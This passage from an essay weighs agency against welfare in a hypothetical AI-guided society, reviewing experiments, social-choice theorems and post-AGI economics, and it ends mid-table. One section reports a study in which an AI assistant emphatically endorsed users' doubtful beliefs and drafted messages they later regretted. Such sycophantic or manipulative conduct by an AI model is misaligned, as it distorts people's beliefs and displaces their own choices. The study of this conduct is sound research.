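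Bartling and colleagues found that decision rights have value beyond the earnings they bring. Principals might still have set their minimums too high out of a habit of asking for more than they would accept, but the experimenters showed them the gambles their choices would produce and let them change their minds, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. Christine Meemann's dissertation, *On the economic value of decision rights*, also found an intrinsic value. It varied with the size of the stakes, the risk and whether people stood to gain or lose, and was higher among people with a stronger preference for self-determination.

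A principal's decision also affects the agent's earnings, so she may value power over him as well as control over her own affairs. A person could want control over her own life without wanting power over others.

### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) removed this conflict of interest in *The Control Premium*. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves answering a quiz question correctly or on a partner answering a different one. By their own estimates of the chances, betting on themselves would have maximized their expected earnings 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from these bets.

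An earlier working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describes the method in detail, with slightly different percentages. It had 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the main groups, each participant looked at every question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that she, or her partner, would get it right. She then made ten choices between bets worth $20, seeing only her own estimates. Suppose she gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 60%. A bet on herself is worth $10 on average and a bet on him $12, so if she bets on herself she pays $2 for control. Overconfidence can't explain this, because she herself rated him more likely to be right. Her estimate should also already reflect any doubts about his ability.

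Most people didn't clearly pay anything. The researchers could identify a consistent limit on what 69 participants would give up for control. By the stricter of two methods, 45 had a limit of zero, 18 would pay an average of about $3 to bet on themselves, and six would pay to bet on their partner. When one estimate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the other, nearly everyone took the better bet.

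People may also prefer to bet on themselves because they know less about a stranger's chances and dislike unknown odds. To test this, the researchers told one group how well the partner had done on a preliminary quiz, how confident he was, and how many earlier participants had answered his question correctly. In this group, the share of bets that only a taste for control could explain was 0.4 percentage points, compared with about four to six points in the other groups. But the average amount that people would give up for control was higher. Owens and colleagues conclude that a taste for control is distinct from a dislike of unknown odds. That seems premature, since the group had only 26 people and the two measures gave conflicting results.

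After placing the bet, these participants still had to answer the question, so they were also paying for the result to depend on their own effort and skill. This is closer to wanting to achieve something than to wanting to make a choice.

### Turning down a better adviser

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) offered people a computer algorithm as an adviser, much like the advisers in Guided World except that it worked openly. They analysed the choices of 50 people recruited through University College London, who picked the better of two coloured shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10, and in others the wrong one lost £10. The participants first practised for 120 rounds, looking for rules that might make some shapes better. There weren't any, and everyone was right exactly half the time, so choosing for themselves was worth an average of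 £5 in each round with a prize.

In another 120 rounds, participants could let an algorithm choose instead. They saw its success rate and fee, which both changed from round to round. An algorithm that was right 80% of the time and charged nothing would be worth £8. On average, people were equally likely to keep the choice or hand it over when the algorithm was worth £8.15. They slightly overrated themselves, guessing that they were right 57% of the time. Allowing for this, the algorithm still had to be worth £2.50 more than they thought their own choice was worth, or £3.53 more in the rounds with losses.

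They actually lost much less money, because many of the algorithms were no better than choosing for oneself. Participants received £7 plus the average result of ten randomly chosen rounds, and keeping too many choices reduced their expected pay by only about 70p. Someone might pay that much to make half an hour more interesting and still let a competent adviser manage her pension.

Overconfidence is harder to rule out here than in the quiz experiment. Each participant estimated her accuracy only once, at the end, but she saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate, so she may have kept the choices she had a strong hunch about. Participants also never saw how a round turned out, so they had to take the success rates on trust.

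Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think that people knew they were losing money, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. But a participant could know that she had chosen wrongly in about a quarter of the rounds without knowing that most of her mistakes were refusals to delegate. If she thought her mistakes were split about evenly between delegating too often and too rarely, she wasn't knowingly paying for control.

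People may also be content with much less than full control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly change the prediction. Guided World already leaves people more to do than adjust a forecast. If a small adjustment is enough, the designers of a managed society could satisfy much of the demand for control with little loss of happiness.

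### Enjoyment and regret

A person who enjoys deciding may pay to do it, just as she would pay to see a film. *The intrinsic value of choice* suggests how people could come to enjoy control. What we choose for ourselves often suits us better than what others choose for us, and getting something by our own actions teaches us how to get it again. People might then still want control in a laboratory where it loses them money. Silverstein explains the wish for truth in much the same way.

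If people keep control because they enjoy it, a hedonist can count control as a source of welfare. A desire theorist can say that they got something they wanted, and a list theorist can say that control is itself part of what makes their lives go well. The results don't support the claim that control has value beyond welfare, because participants paid to keep control for themselves. In a better test, researchers would ask people to pay for strangers to keep control, after convincing them that it would not make the strangers better off.

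Fear of regret could make people keep decisions or give them up. Someone might keep a choice because she would hate to have trusted a bad adviser, or hand it over so that a loss wouldn't be her fault. If regret over being at fault were stronger, people should delegate more when they can only lose. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no such difference, but participants never learned the result of any round, so they had no particular choice to regret.

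DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, asked people how satisfied they were with their results. People who had been free to choose were more satisfied with their gains, but choosing made no difference to how they felt about losses. In a card task, participants preferred to have a choice between gains. When they faced losses, they were "trading freedom of choice to minimize financial losses", in the words of the paper's subtitle. This suggests that people's desire for control depends partly on whether they face gains or losses. They might be less resistant to an adviser who offered only to limit disasters than to one who offered to arrange successes.

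In experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), and Cettolin and Riedl (2019), some participants let a randomising device choose between gambles for them, sometimes at a cost to themselves. The device chose at random, so they can't have thought it had better judgement. This is better evidence that some people avoid choosing than cases where people give up a choice to save money, which they might do without disliking the choice. A society that insisted on everybody making their own decisions could be a burden to people who avoid choosing, even if the decisions turned out well.

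### Things people have made themselves

People usually dislike effort and want more pay for harder work. Yet Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, cite research in which people rated their jobs among both their least pleasant and their most rewarding activities. They tested whether working on something makes people value it more.

In their first experiment, 52 participants at a university either assembled a plain IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. They then bid for the box with their own money, under rules that gave them no reason to bid more or less than they thought it was worth. Those who had built their box bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. The boxes were identical, and the builders had no chance to customize them.

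In another experiment, with 106 participants, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for it on average. Others bid 5 cents for these amateur efforts and 27 cents for origami made by experts. The folders may have bid more than others did simply because they thought their origami was good. When 14 more people folded cranes, they bid 19 cents and expected the average student to bid 21. The storage boxes are better evidence that people value having made something themselves, because a builder could hardly think that her box was better made than another from the same kit.

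The third product was a Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces. The 118 participants worked in pairs, and each bid for their own set and their partner's. People who had built their sets bid about twice as much for their own as for their partner's. Among those who had built a set and then taken it apart, or who had received one already built, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Taking a set apart shouldn't have made it much less useful, since anyone who won it could rebuild it in a few minutes. Norton and colleagues infer that effort raises the value of a thing only if the work is completed, and they found the same when people failed to finish.

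This fits Hurka's view better than Bradford's. Taking a set apart undoes the goal the builder had reached but doesn't reduce the effort that went into building it. Bradford could reply that assembling a dozen Lego pieces takes too little effort to count as an achievement, and that what people will pay for a toy may not reflect the value of having built it.

The researchers also told participants to build the items, so the results don't show that anyone would have chosen to do it. People may grow fond of a box they assembled and still wish it had come ready-made. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes pay to work. Norton and colleagues mention Build-a-Bear shops, which charge customers extra to make their own teddy bears, and farms where visitors pay to harvest their own food. But a father who makes a bear with his daughter is also paying for time with her, and he might pay just as much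 if they didn't have to stuff the bear.

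## Studies of people who lose work, receive money or rely on AI advice

A single afternoon's activity makes little difference to anyone's life, so researchers have to study people over weeks or years to learn whether they need something to do in order to live well. People who have lost their jobs are an obvious group to start with. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman from Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its industry in the 1930s. She said that the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money.

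Her remark suggests that work had given her something besides wages, but comparing people who have jobs with people who don't can't easily confirm this. Among the Rohingya refugees whom Hussam and colleagues studied in Bangladesh, those who hadn't worked in the past month were 14 percentage points more likely to show signs of depression. Some may have been depressed because they had no money, and depression may have kept others from working. A better test would give some jobless people a job and others the same money without one.

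### Work and cash in a refugee camp

Hussam and colleagues ran this test with 745 refugees aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women. None had worked in the previous two weeks, and the law barred them from formal jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each block of the camp to one of three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | What people did | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Recorded their neighbours' activities, about three days a week | 450 taka on average ($5.30) |
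| Cash | Answered a five-minute survey each week | 450 taka |
| Control | Answered the same survey | 50 taka ($0.60) |

On average these people had savings of only 195 taka, so 450 taka a week mattered to them. Each worker picked fifteen neighbours and, four times a day, ticked pictures showing what those neighbours were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers explained that charities would use the records to plan services. Many workers made mistakes at first, but mistakes were rare by the third week.

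The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and a sense of control over events, into one index of psychological well-being. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 units and cash raised it by 0.06, though the effect of cash could easily be chance. Workers' symptoms of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, nearly as large as the difference in symptoms between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar and those who hadn't. The workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, which a wish to please their employer could hardly explain.

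After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka to answer a short survey instead, and 55% of all the workers still preferred to work unpaid. In the abstract of the published article, Hussam and colleagues put the share who would forgo cash to go on working for free at 66%. By either figure, most workers turned down about as much money as the average participant had saved. They had already done the job for two months, so they knew what they were choosing.

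It is less clear what they liked about it. Hussam and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Some workers got a calendar showing their working days in advance, but they felt no better than those who learned their schedule week by week. Planning ahead therefore doesn't seem to have been what helped.
- People who had been more idle before the study didn't benefit more, so relief from boredom probably wasn't the main reason.
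- Workers had only slightly more conversations than people who received cash, and the extra ones took place on days off.
- Half the participants received a certificate they could show to future employers. It made no difference to how the workers felt.

The most promising explanation is that men who are used to being breadwinners may feel diminished by a handout. Hussam and colleagues suggest this but don't claim to have settled the question. They asked people to rate themselves on a scale where the person who brings most value to their family is a 10. Men rated themselves higher if they had worked and lower if they had only received cash, whereas women rated themselves higher in both cases.

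This is better evidence for the value of being useful than for the value of running one's own life. The workers had to make an effort and learn to do the job properly, so they may have achieved something small. But they had little autonomy at work, since they didn't choose the task or the days and could lose pay if they did the task badly. They still came to feel more in control of their lives. If people generally respond this way, the advisers in Guided World could provide the same benefit by giving everyone a suitable job.

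The comparison between work and cash also depends on how one measures welfare. Of the seven measures, only life satisfaction rose significantly in the cash group as well as the work group. Someone who thinks welfare is a person's own judgement of her life could conclude that the money did these people about as much good as the job. A hedonist would give more weight to depression and stress, which work improved more than cash did.

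### Winning money

The refugees received cash for only two months, and they were still very poor. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) studied the effects of much larger sums in a rich country. They surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared only players who had the same chance of winning each prize, because people who buy many tickets may differ from people who buy few.

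Every $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small effect didn't seem to fade over the years. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large, and neither was clearly different from zero. As in the refugee camp, money improved how people judged their lives more than how they felt.

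Most of the improvement seems to have come from feeling financially secure. When Lindqvist and colleagues accounted for how satisfied people were with their finances, the effect on life satisfaction shrank by 73%. Winners may also have been slightly more satisfied with their spare time, though that result could be due to chance. Earlier research found that Swedish winners worked a little less and spread the reduction over many years.

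These winners did not break down, as some critics of a leisured society expect people to do when they no longer have to earn everything they have. But few of the winners could have stopped working for good. Most of the evidence comes from prizes between $100,000 and $800,000, while the median household had a disposable income of $47,000 a year. A $400,000 prize would replace that income for about eight and a half years. The players were also fairly old by the time of the survey, and half of them skipped the question about satisfaction with work, probably because they had retired. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how unearned money affects people's feelings about their jobs.

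### How a society without work would differ

People who lose their jobs today usually lose other things too. They may run short of money, feel ashamed, and find that their friends are busy on weekdays. A laid-off engineer of 60 may spend his mornings in the garden just as a retired one does, but only the laid-off engineer has to explain to his neighbours why he isn't at work. In a society where nobody needed to work, he wouldn't have to explain, and his neighbours would have time to spend with him.

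The refugee camp already resembles such a society in some ways. Only 11% of the people in the study had worked in the previous month, so being out of work was normal. A typical man spent three hours a day socialising, so they weren't isolated either. Yet 78% showed signs of depression at the start of the study. They had recently fled massacres and lived in poverty, with little freedom to leave the camp, so this isn't good evidence that shared leisure makes people miserable. A job might do much less for people who are safe and can fill their days with things they enjoy.

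The finding about families could count either way. If a man feels better because his wages help to feed his children, he would lose that benefit in Bostrom's world, where his family has everything it needs. But he may feel worthless without wages only because he grew up expecting to earn them. His grandchildren might not expect to, especially if they grew up in the culture of leisure that Bostrom recommends. A study of eight weeks of work can't show how people would feel after a generation without it.

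These studies are also limited because they mostly measure satisfaction and distress. If a drug relieved the refugees' depression and improved all their other scores as much as the job did, they would be just as well off by these measures, even though they were still idle. The scores can therefore show that work helps people feel better, but not whether it has value of its own. The offer of unpaid work doesn't settle that either, because the workers were choosing for themselves, like the people who paid for control in the laboratory.

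### Handing decisions to an AI assistant

People can also give up agency while still busy, by letting someone else decide what they should think or do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models classified and summarised the conversations.

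Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into putting jobs before wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it might write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

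This definition concerns autonomy and contact with reality more than agency. Sharma and colleagues don't count people as disempowered when they rely on someone else's judgement or lose a skill, as long as they still see their situation accurately and act on their own values. So a woman who lets an assistant plan her week may lose a good deal of agency without being disempowered in this sense. The surgeon in Guided World whose mistakes the advisers secretly fix would be disempowered, because she has false beliefs about her own operations.

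A single conversation rarely reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Typically, the user suggested something doubtful, for example that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against her, and the assistant agreed emphatically. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

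Some users handed over decisions as well as beliefs. They asked the assistant whether a partner was manipulative and accepted its verdict, or had it write romantic messages, with instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. One summary describes people who asked whether to shower or eat first. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, many people gave up money to keep trivial choices about coloured shapes. But people who bring a decision to an assistant already want help with it, and some of these users were in a crisis.

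The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was above average even when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show whether the same people would have been happier with an answer that left more of the decision to them.

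Some users later told the assistant that they regretted sending partners or relatives messages it had drafted. They said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Signs that people had acted against their values appeared in only 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true figure is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant.

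This regret doesn't clearly show that people want to speak for themselves. Many of the messages led to quarrels or rejection, so the senders may mostly have regretted the results. A man who won back his girlfriend with borrowed words has less reason to complain that they weren't his. Regret over messages that had worked would be stronger evidence. In Guided World the advisers' messages would nearly always work, so people there might feel no regret even if they had lost something.

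People who rely on AI advice today may not be getting the happiness that people in Guided World get in return for giving up control. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI systems, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a lasting benefit to well-being. Better AI advisers might help more, so the trials aren't evidence against Guided World as described.

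Unlike the studies of work and money, *Who's in Charge?* doesn't assume that a contented person is doing well. It classes a user who happily believes in an imaginary conspiracy as disempowered. But the researchers define disempowerment on the assumption that true beliefs and authentic choices matter, so a hedonist could accept all their figures without agreeing that the happy believer has lost anything.

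### Which tasks people would miss

Machines will probably take over some parts of people's jobs before they can do all the work, and how much agency workers lose in the meantime depends on which parts go first. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. The questions covered, among other things, whether each task felt pointless, whether it made them happy and how much freedom they had in doing it. The researchers then used a language model to simulate such answers for 10,131 tasks across the economy.

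They compared these ratings with a patent-based index of tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up. Among computer-based tasks, those more exposed to AI scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks involved more in-person meetings, relationship building and attention to other people's emotions. For example, an art director's first sketch of a layout is more exposed than a counsellor's talk with a troubled student.

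Exposure to AI doesn't mean that a machine has taken over a task or will do so. The researchers counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When they used only the answers of real workers, the result for creativity disappeared, but those for happiness and freedom remained. So the study gives some reason to worry that AI will reach the more enjoyable and self-directed parts of people's work, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

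In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used ratings from what appears to be the same group of workers. The more pointless people found a task, the more they wanted AI to do all of it, and the less human involvement they thought it needed. People could feel differently about two parts of the same job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less so.

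If workers could choose, they might use AI to gain agency by handing off the tasks that give them the least. But in Ranjit and colleagues' study, tasks more exposed to AI did not clearly differ in pointlessness from less exposed ones, so there is little sign that AI is especially suited to the tasks people would gladly lose. Employers may also choose differently from workers. Ranjit and colleagues describe a marketing specialist whose AI tool writes whole campaigns, leaving her to edit its drafts rather than start from her own ideas. She still has a job but can claim less credit for the result, which Danaher and Nyholm call an achievement gap.

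These answers are also a poor guide to whether people would want to stop working altogether, because Ghia and colleagues asked about one task at a time. A nurse who would happily let a machine record vital signs may expect to have more time with her patients, and she might answer differently if the machine would also care for the patients.

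## Conflicts between protecting choice and giving everyone what they prefer

A society might try to protect people's choices and also give them what they want by letting each person decide how much help to accept. A nurse, for example, could have a machine take vital signs and keep the rest of her work. But the two aims can conflict, even in a society of two people. A related proof implies that anyone who values agency separately from welfare will sometimes have to prefer an outcome that is worse for everybody.

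### Two people and one book

The conflict between the two aims comes from Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen thinks a society should leave people free in purely personal matters, such as whether to sleep on their backs or their bellies, however nosy their neighbours are. He looks for a method of ranking outcomes that meets four conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works whatever preferences people have.
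- *Weak Pareto principle.* If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks higher.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people each have a personal matter to decide. For each of them there is a pair of outcomes, and whichever of the pair she prefers ranks higher.
- *No cycles.* The ranking never goes round in a circle.

Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* explains that Vilfredo Pareto proposed the principle named after him to get around the difficulty of measuring satisfaction. The Pareto principle is hard to reject because it never requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

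Sen's example is about two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either one of the men reads it or no one does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude's preferences | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd's preferences | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude dislikes the book but would sooner suffer it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy making Prude read it even more. The ranking then goes wrong in three steps:

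1. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, that is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, that is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

"Prude" is therefore above "Lewd", "Lewd" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Prude". Whichever outcome society picks, another one ranks higher.

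The conflict can arise even if the two personal matters have no outcome in common. Suppose Ann decides between *w* and *x* and prefers *w*, while Bob decides between *y* and *z* and prefers *y*. If both also prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, then *w* beats *x*, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *w*.

This conflict can arise even when no one is prudish or spiteful. For example, a sister dislikes the idea of a personal adviser, her brother would love to have one, and only one is available. She would rather put up with it herself than watch him become dependent. He would rather she had it, because he thinks she needs it more. Both therefore prefer giving the adviser to her rather than to him, even though he wants it and she doesn't.

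### What each response gives up

Economists argued about Sen's result for decades, with rounds of replies in 1971 and 1996, according to the historical review *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023). Each response has to drop or weaken at least one of his conditions.

The cycle wouldn't arise if people cared mainly about their own lives, but assuming that they do means giving up the unrestricted domain. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that people who share the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom can't easily take this way out. On his republican account, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Freedom that lasts only while the neighbours aren't nosy seems to depend on goodwill in much the same way. This matters for autonomy as defined here, which also requires that nobody dominates a person.

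Another response keeps nosy preferences but gives them no weight. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses this as "laundering" preferences. Lewd would then read the book, since he wants to and Prude doesn't. This gives up the Pareto principle as Sen states it, because both men would still prefer Prude to read it. But it can still keep the principle that an outcome is better if everyone is better *off* in it. If, as Parfit suggests, only desires about one's own life count towards welfare, Prude is no better off for keeping the book from Lewd, and he spends a week reading a novel he hates. So Sen's example shows a conflict between liberty and unanimous preference, which isn't always the same as everyone's welfare.

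A third option is to let people waive their rights. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, would let Prude waive his right not to read the book. Prude might well do so, because Lewd is entitled to read it and can threaten to. Chang ranks Prude reading the book above nobody reading it if Lewd can carry out that threat, and below if Lewd can't get the book. The ranking of two outcomes therefore depends on whether a third is possible, which violates a condition that economists call independence. Chang finds nothing absurd in this, since people often waive rights because of what would happen otherwise. But someone would also have to make sure that Prude read the book and Lewd didn't, and a liberal may not want anyone to enforce that.

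In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick does not treat rights as part of society's ranking of outcomes. People settle their personal matters by exercising their rights, and society ranks only the outcomes that remain. Prude declines the book, Lewd reads it, and both end up with a result they like less than another. Nozick can accept this because he does not think rights exist to produce the outcome people like best.

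### An outcome that is worse for everyone

Sen's cycle depends on people having unusual preferences. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) make an argument without that requirement in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. They direct it against every view that counts something besides how well off people are, including the beliefs that punishments should fit the crime and that governments should promote people's capabilities instead of their welfare.

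Suppose for now that the same people could live in either of the two worlds and that each would have a welfare of 80 in both. Someone who thinks agency has value separate from welfare adds 5 points for each person in Self-run World.

1. She ranks Self-run World higher, by 85 to 80, although everyone is equally well off in both.
2. Now give everyone in Guided World slightly better coffee, which raises each person's welfare to 81.
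3. Her ranking is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in what people have makes only a small change in how good she thinks the outcome is. Guided World rises to 81, which is still less than 85.
4. Everyone is better off in Guided World, but she ranks it lower. She has violated the Pareto principle.

In general, let *F* be any continuous ranking that ranks outcome *x* above outcome *y*, so that *F(x) > F(y)*, even though each person has the same welfare in both. Giving everyone in *y* a little more of some good makes each person better off than in *x*, but if the amount is small enough, *F* still ranks *x* higher. A continuous ranking can avoid this only if it never ranks one outcome above another when each person's welfare is the same in both, which means that only welfare counts.

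The 5 points also measure how much welfare someone who holds this view would let each person lose for the sake of agency.

One way to avoid the conflict is to give up continuity. As Chang notes, a person could rank outcomes by welfare and use fairness, or in this case agency, only to break ties. This ranking would never violate the Pareto principle, but agency would hardly ever affect it, since a single better cup of coffee would outweigh agency. Chang instead proposes giving non-welfare values priority over welfare unless everyone would gain by setting them aside. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, object that the smallest saving in administrative costs would then outweigh the greatest unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only where everyone would agree to waive their claim.

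That reply works if being better off means getting what one prefers. It is weaker if being better off means being happier, because someone could be happier in Guided World and still refuse to move there. Chang's proposal also makes the choice between the worlds depend on very few people. If a million people would be much happier in Guided World and one gambler would be slightly less happy, not everyone gains, so agency could determine the choice.

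The argument also needs some good that everyone would like more of. People in a very rich society might already have all the coffee they want, like the survey participants who asked for only moderate happiness. But Kaplow and Shavell could then reverse the argument by taking a little from everyone in Self-run World. A bigger limitation is that the Pareto principle compares the same people in two outcomes. If Guided World and Self-run World lay centuries ahead, they would probably have entirely different inhabitants, so nobody would be better off in one than in the other. The argument would then need a stronger principle, under which we match the people of one world with those of the other and check whether each is better off than her counterpart.

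The most important assumption is about what welfare includes. If running her own life is part of a person's welfare, it is already included in the 80 points. For the two worlds to be equal, people in Guided World must have enough extra comfort to make up for the control they lack, and it is much less clear why anyone should still add 5 points to Self-run World. Someone who adds them anyway may be counting that control twice. For a desire theorist, though, the conflict returns if the advisers have removed people's wish to run their own lives.

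### The published replies

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept the proof but say that it shows less than it seems to. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) explain in their reply that social choice theorists define welfarism by two restrictions. The first is that only people's welfare may affect the ranking within a single society. The second is that the way of ranking may not differ between societies for reasons unrelated to welfare. Without further assumptions, the proof establishes only the first restriction.

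A planner could let facts other than welfare affect her judgements without ever violating the Pareto principle. Within each society she would rank outcomes by welfare alone, but she might give extra weight to the worst off in societies with a long tradition of self-government. Kaplow and Shavell agree that this is possible but call it irrelevant, because the views they criticise use such facts to distinguish outcomes within one society. They seem to be right about the two worlds. The planner's method wouldn't let her prefer Self-run World when the same people have the same level of welfare in both, because that would be ranking outcomes within one society by something other than welfare.

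An (2023), in *A note on welfarist versus non-welfarist social welfare function*, claims that Kaplow and Shavell's result fails even within one society. In An's model, a ranking that starts from non-welfarist aims has the same form as a welfarist one, so it obeys the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell could reply that they don't object to such a ranking, whatever its author's aims, because it never ranks one outcome above another when everyone's welfare is the same in both. For the same reason, the ranking would not help someone who wants agency to count apart from its effect on welfare.

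A defender of separate value can also accept the conclusion, since she already denies that an outcome is better whenever everyone is better off. The argument doesn't refute her view, but it does show that the view is incompatible with this principle, which most people find obvious. She also has to be careful with her examples. Readers probably find "Surely nobody should give up running her own life for better coffee" convincing because they assume that the person would be worse off, although the example stipulates that she wouldn't be.

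### Markets, and what AI could do to them

Protecting choice is often compatible with satisfying preferences. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, if people buy and sell freely under four conditions, nobody can then be made better off without making someone else worse off. Markets must cover everything that matters to people, no buyer or seller may be big enough to set prices, nobody's actions may affect others in ways that prices leave out, and there must always be some slight change to what each person has that they would prefer. Prude and Lewd don't meet these conditions, since each cares about what the other reads and neither pays for the effect.

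The proof starts by supposing that another possible distribution of goods would make one woman better off and nobody worse off. Her new basket must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought something they liked better. So the new baskets together cost more than the old ones. But firms are already producing the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the new distribution isn't possible.

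Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that this theorem takes people's autonomy for granted. It treats the person who chooses as the person who benefits, her preferences as given, and machines as mere tools. Perrier writes welfare as *W(x, r, s)*, where *x* is a person's goods, *r* her rights to make her own decisions, and *s* the institutions around her. The theorem still holds if several further conditions do:

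- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection.
- A system that chooses for someone serves her welfare, or else she faces a charge for the difference that brings its choices back into line with her welfare.
- Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or wants without paying for it or answering to some authority.
- Buyers can verify what they are getting and who is liable for it.
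- Society has settled in advance whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does.

The proof then works as before, except that the baskets also include rights. If a condition fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Kaplow and Shavell's argument doesn't apply because Perrier counts autonomy as part of welfare.

The guarantee is also limited because Perrier compares only outcomes with the same institutions and the same legally protected rights. Guided World and Self-run World differ in both, so each could be efficient by this standard, and the theorem wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

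Perrier considers the objection that autonomy is just one more thing people want, which economists can count among people's preferences. Perrier replies that this works only if those preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation, because autonomy is also a condition under which people form and express preferences. AI systems could interfere with both how people form preferences and how they express them.

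An assistant that shops for a woman acts on its estimate of what is good for her. An observer can learn from the purchases what the assistant scored highest, which may not be what she would have chosen. Perrier shows that a limit on the errors in the assistant's scores also limits how much worse its choice can be. If every score is within 3 points of the basket's true value to her, the assistant's choice is at most 6 points worse than the best one. For example, baskets worth 50 and 44 might both score 47, so the assistant could choose the one worth 44. But applying this limit requires knowing how large the errors can be, and an observer can't learn that from the purchases alone.

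Manipulation is harder to correct than pollution. A family living beside a smoky factory can say how much they would pay for clean air. But manipulation changes the preferences that economists use to measure the harm, as Perrier (2026) points out in a companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies*. A woman might have paid a good deal to keep making her own decisions before she had an AI assistant, and a year later might pay as much to avoid making any. A regulator who wanted to charge the assistant's maker for this change would have to decide which of these preferences to use, and under the later ones the change would count as a benefit.

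Perrier treats a change in someone's preferences as harmless if it comes from their own learning or from public information, and as potentially a problem if someone else caused it. By this test, the advisers in Guided World would be at fault if they secretly removed people's wish to be in charge. The test is harder to apply to a woman who asks an assistant most of her questions, because what she learns for herself and what the assistant leads her to want may come from the same conversations.

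## Methods for ranking whole possible futures

If an AI assistant may have changed people's preferences, a planner who can't rely on them could instead score each future on the things that make a future good, then combine the scores. Suppose only happiness and self-direction matter, and each is scored from 0 to 1. Guided World gets 0.9 for happiness and 0.2 for self-direction, while Self-run World gets 0.8 for both. Nobody knows how to measure self-direction across a whole society, so these figures only illustrate how much the ranking depends on how the scores are combined.

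### Four rules for two worlds

The planner could rank the worlds by happiness alone, by a weighted sum of their scores, or by the product of their scores. The planner could also rule out any world below a minimum level of self-direction, say 0.5. In the table, *w* is the share of the weight given to self-direction, and the last column shows a much less happy version of Self-run World.

| Rule | Guided World | Self-run World | Self-run World with happiness of 0.5 |
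|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
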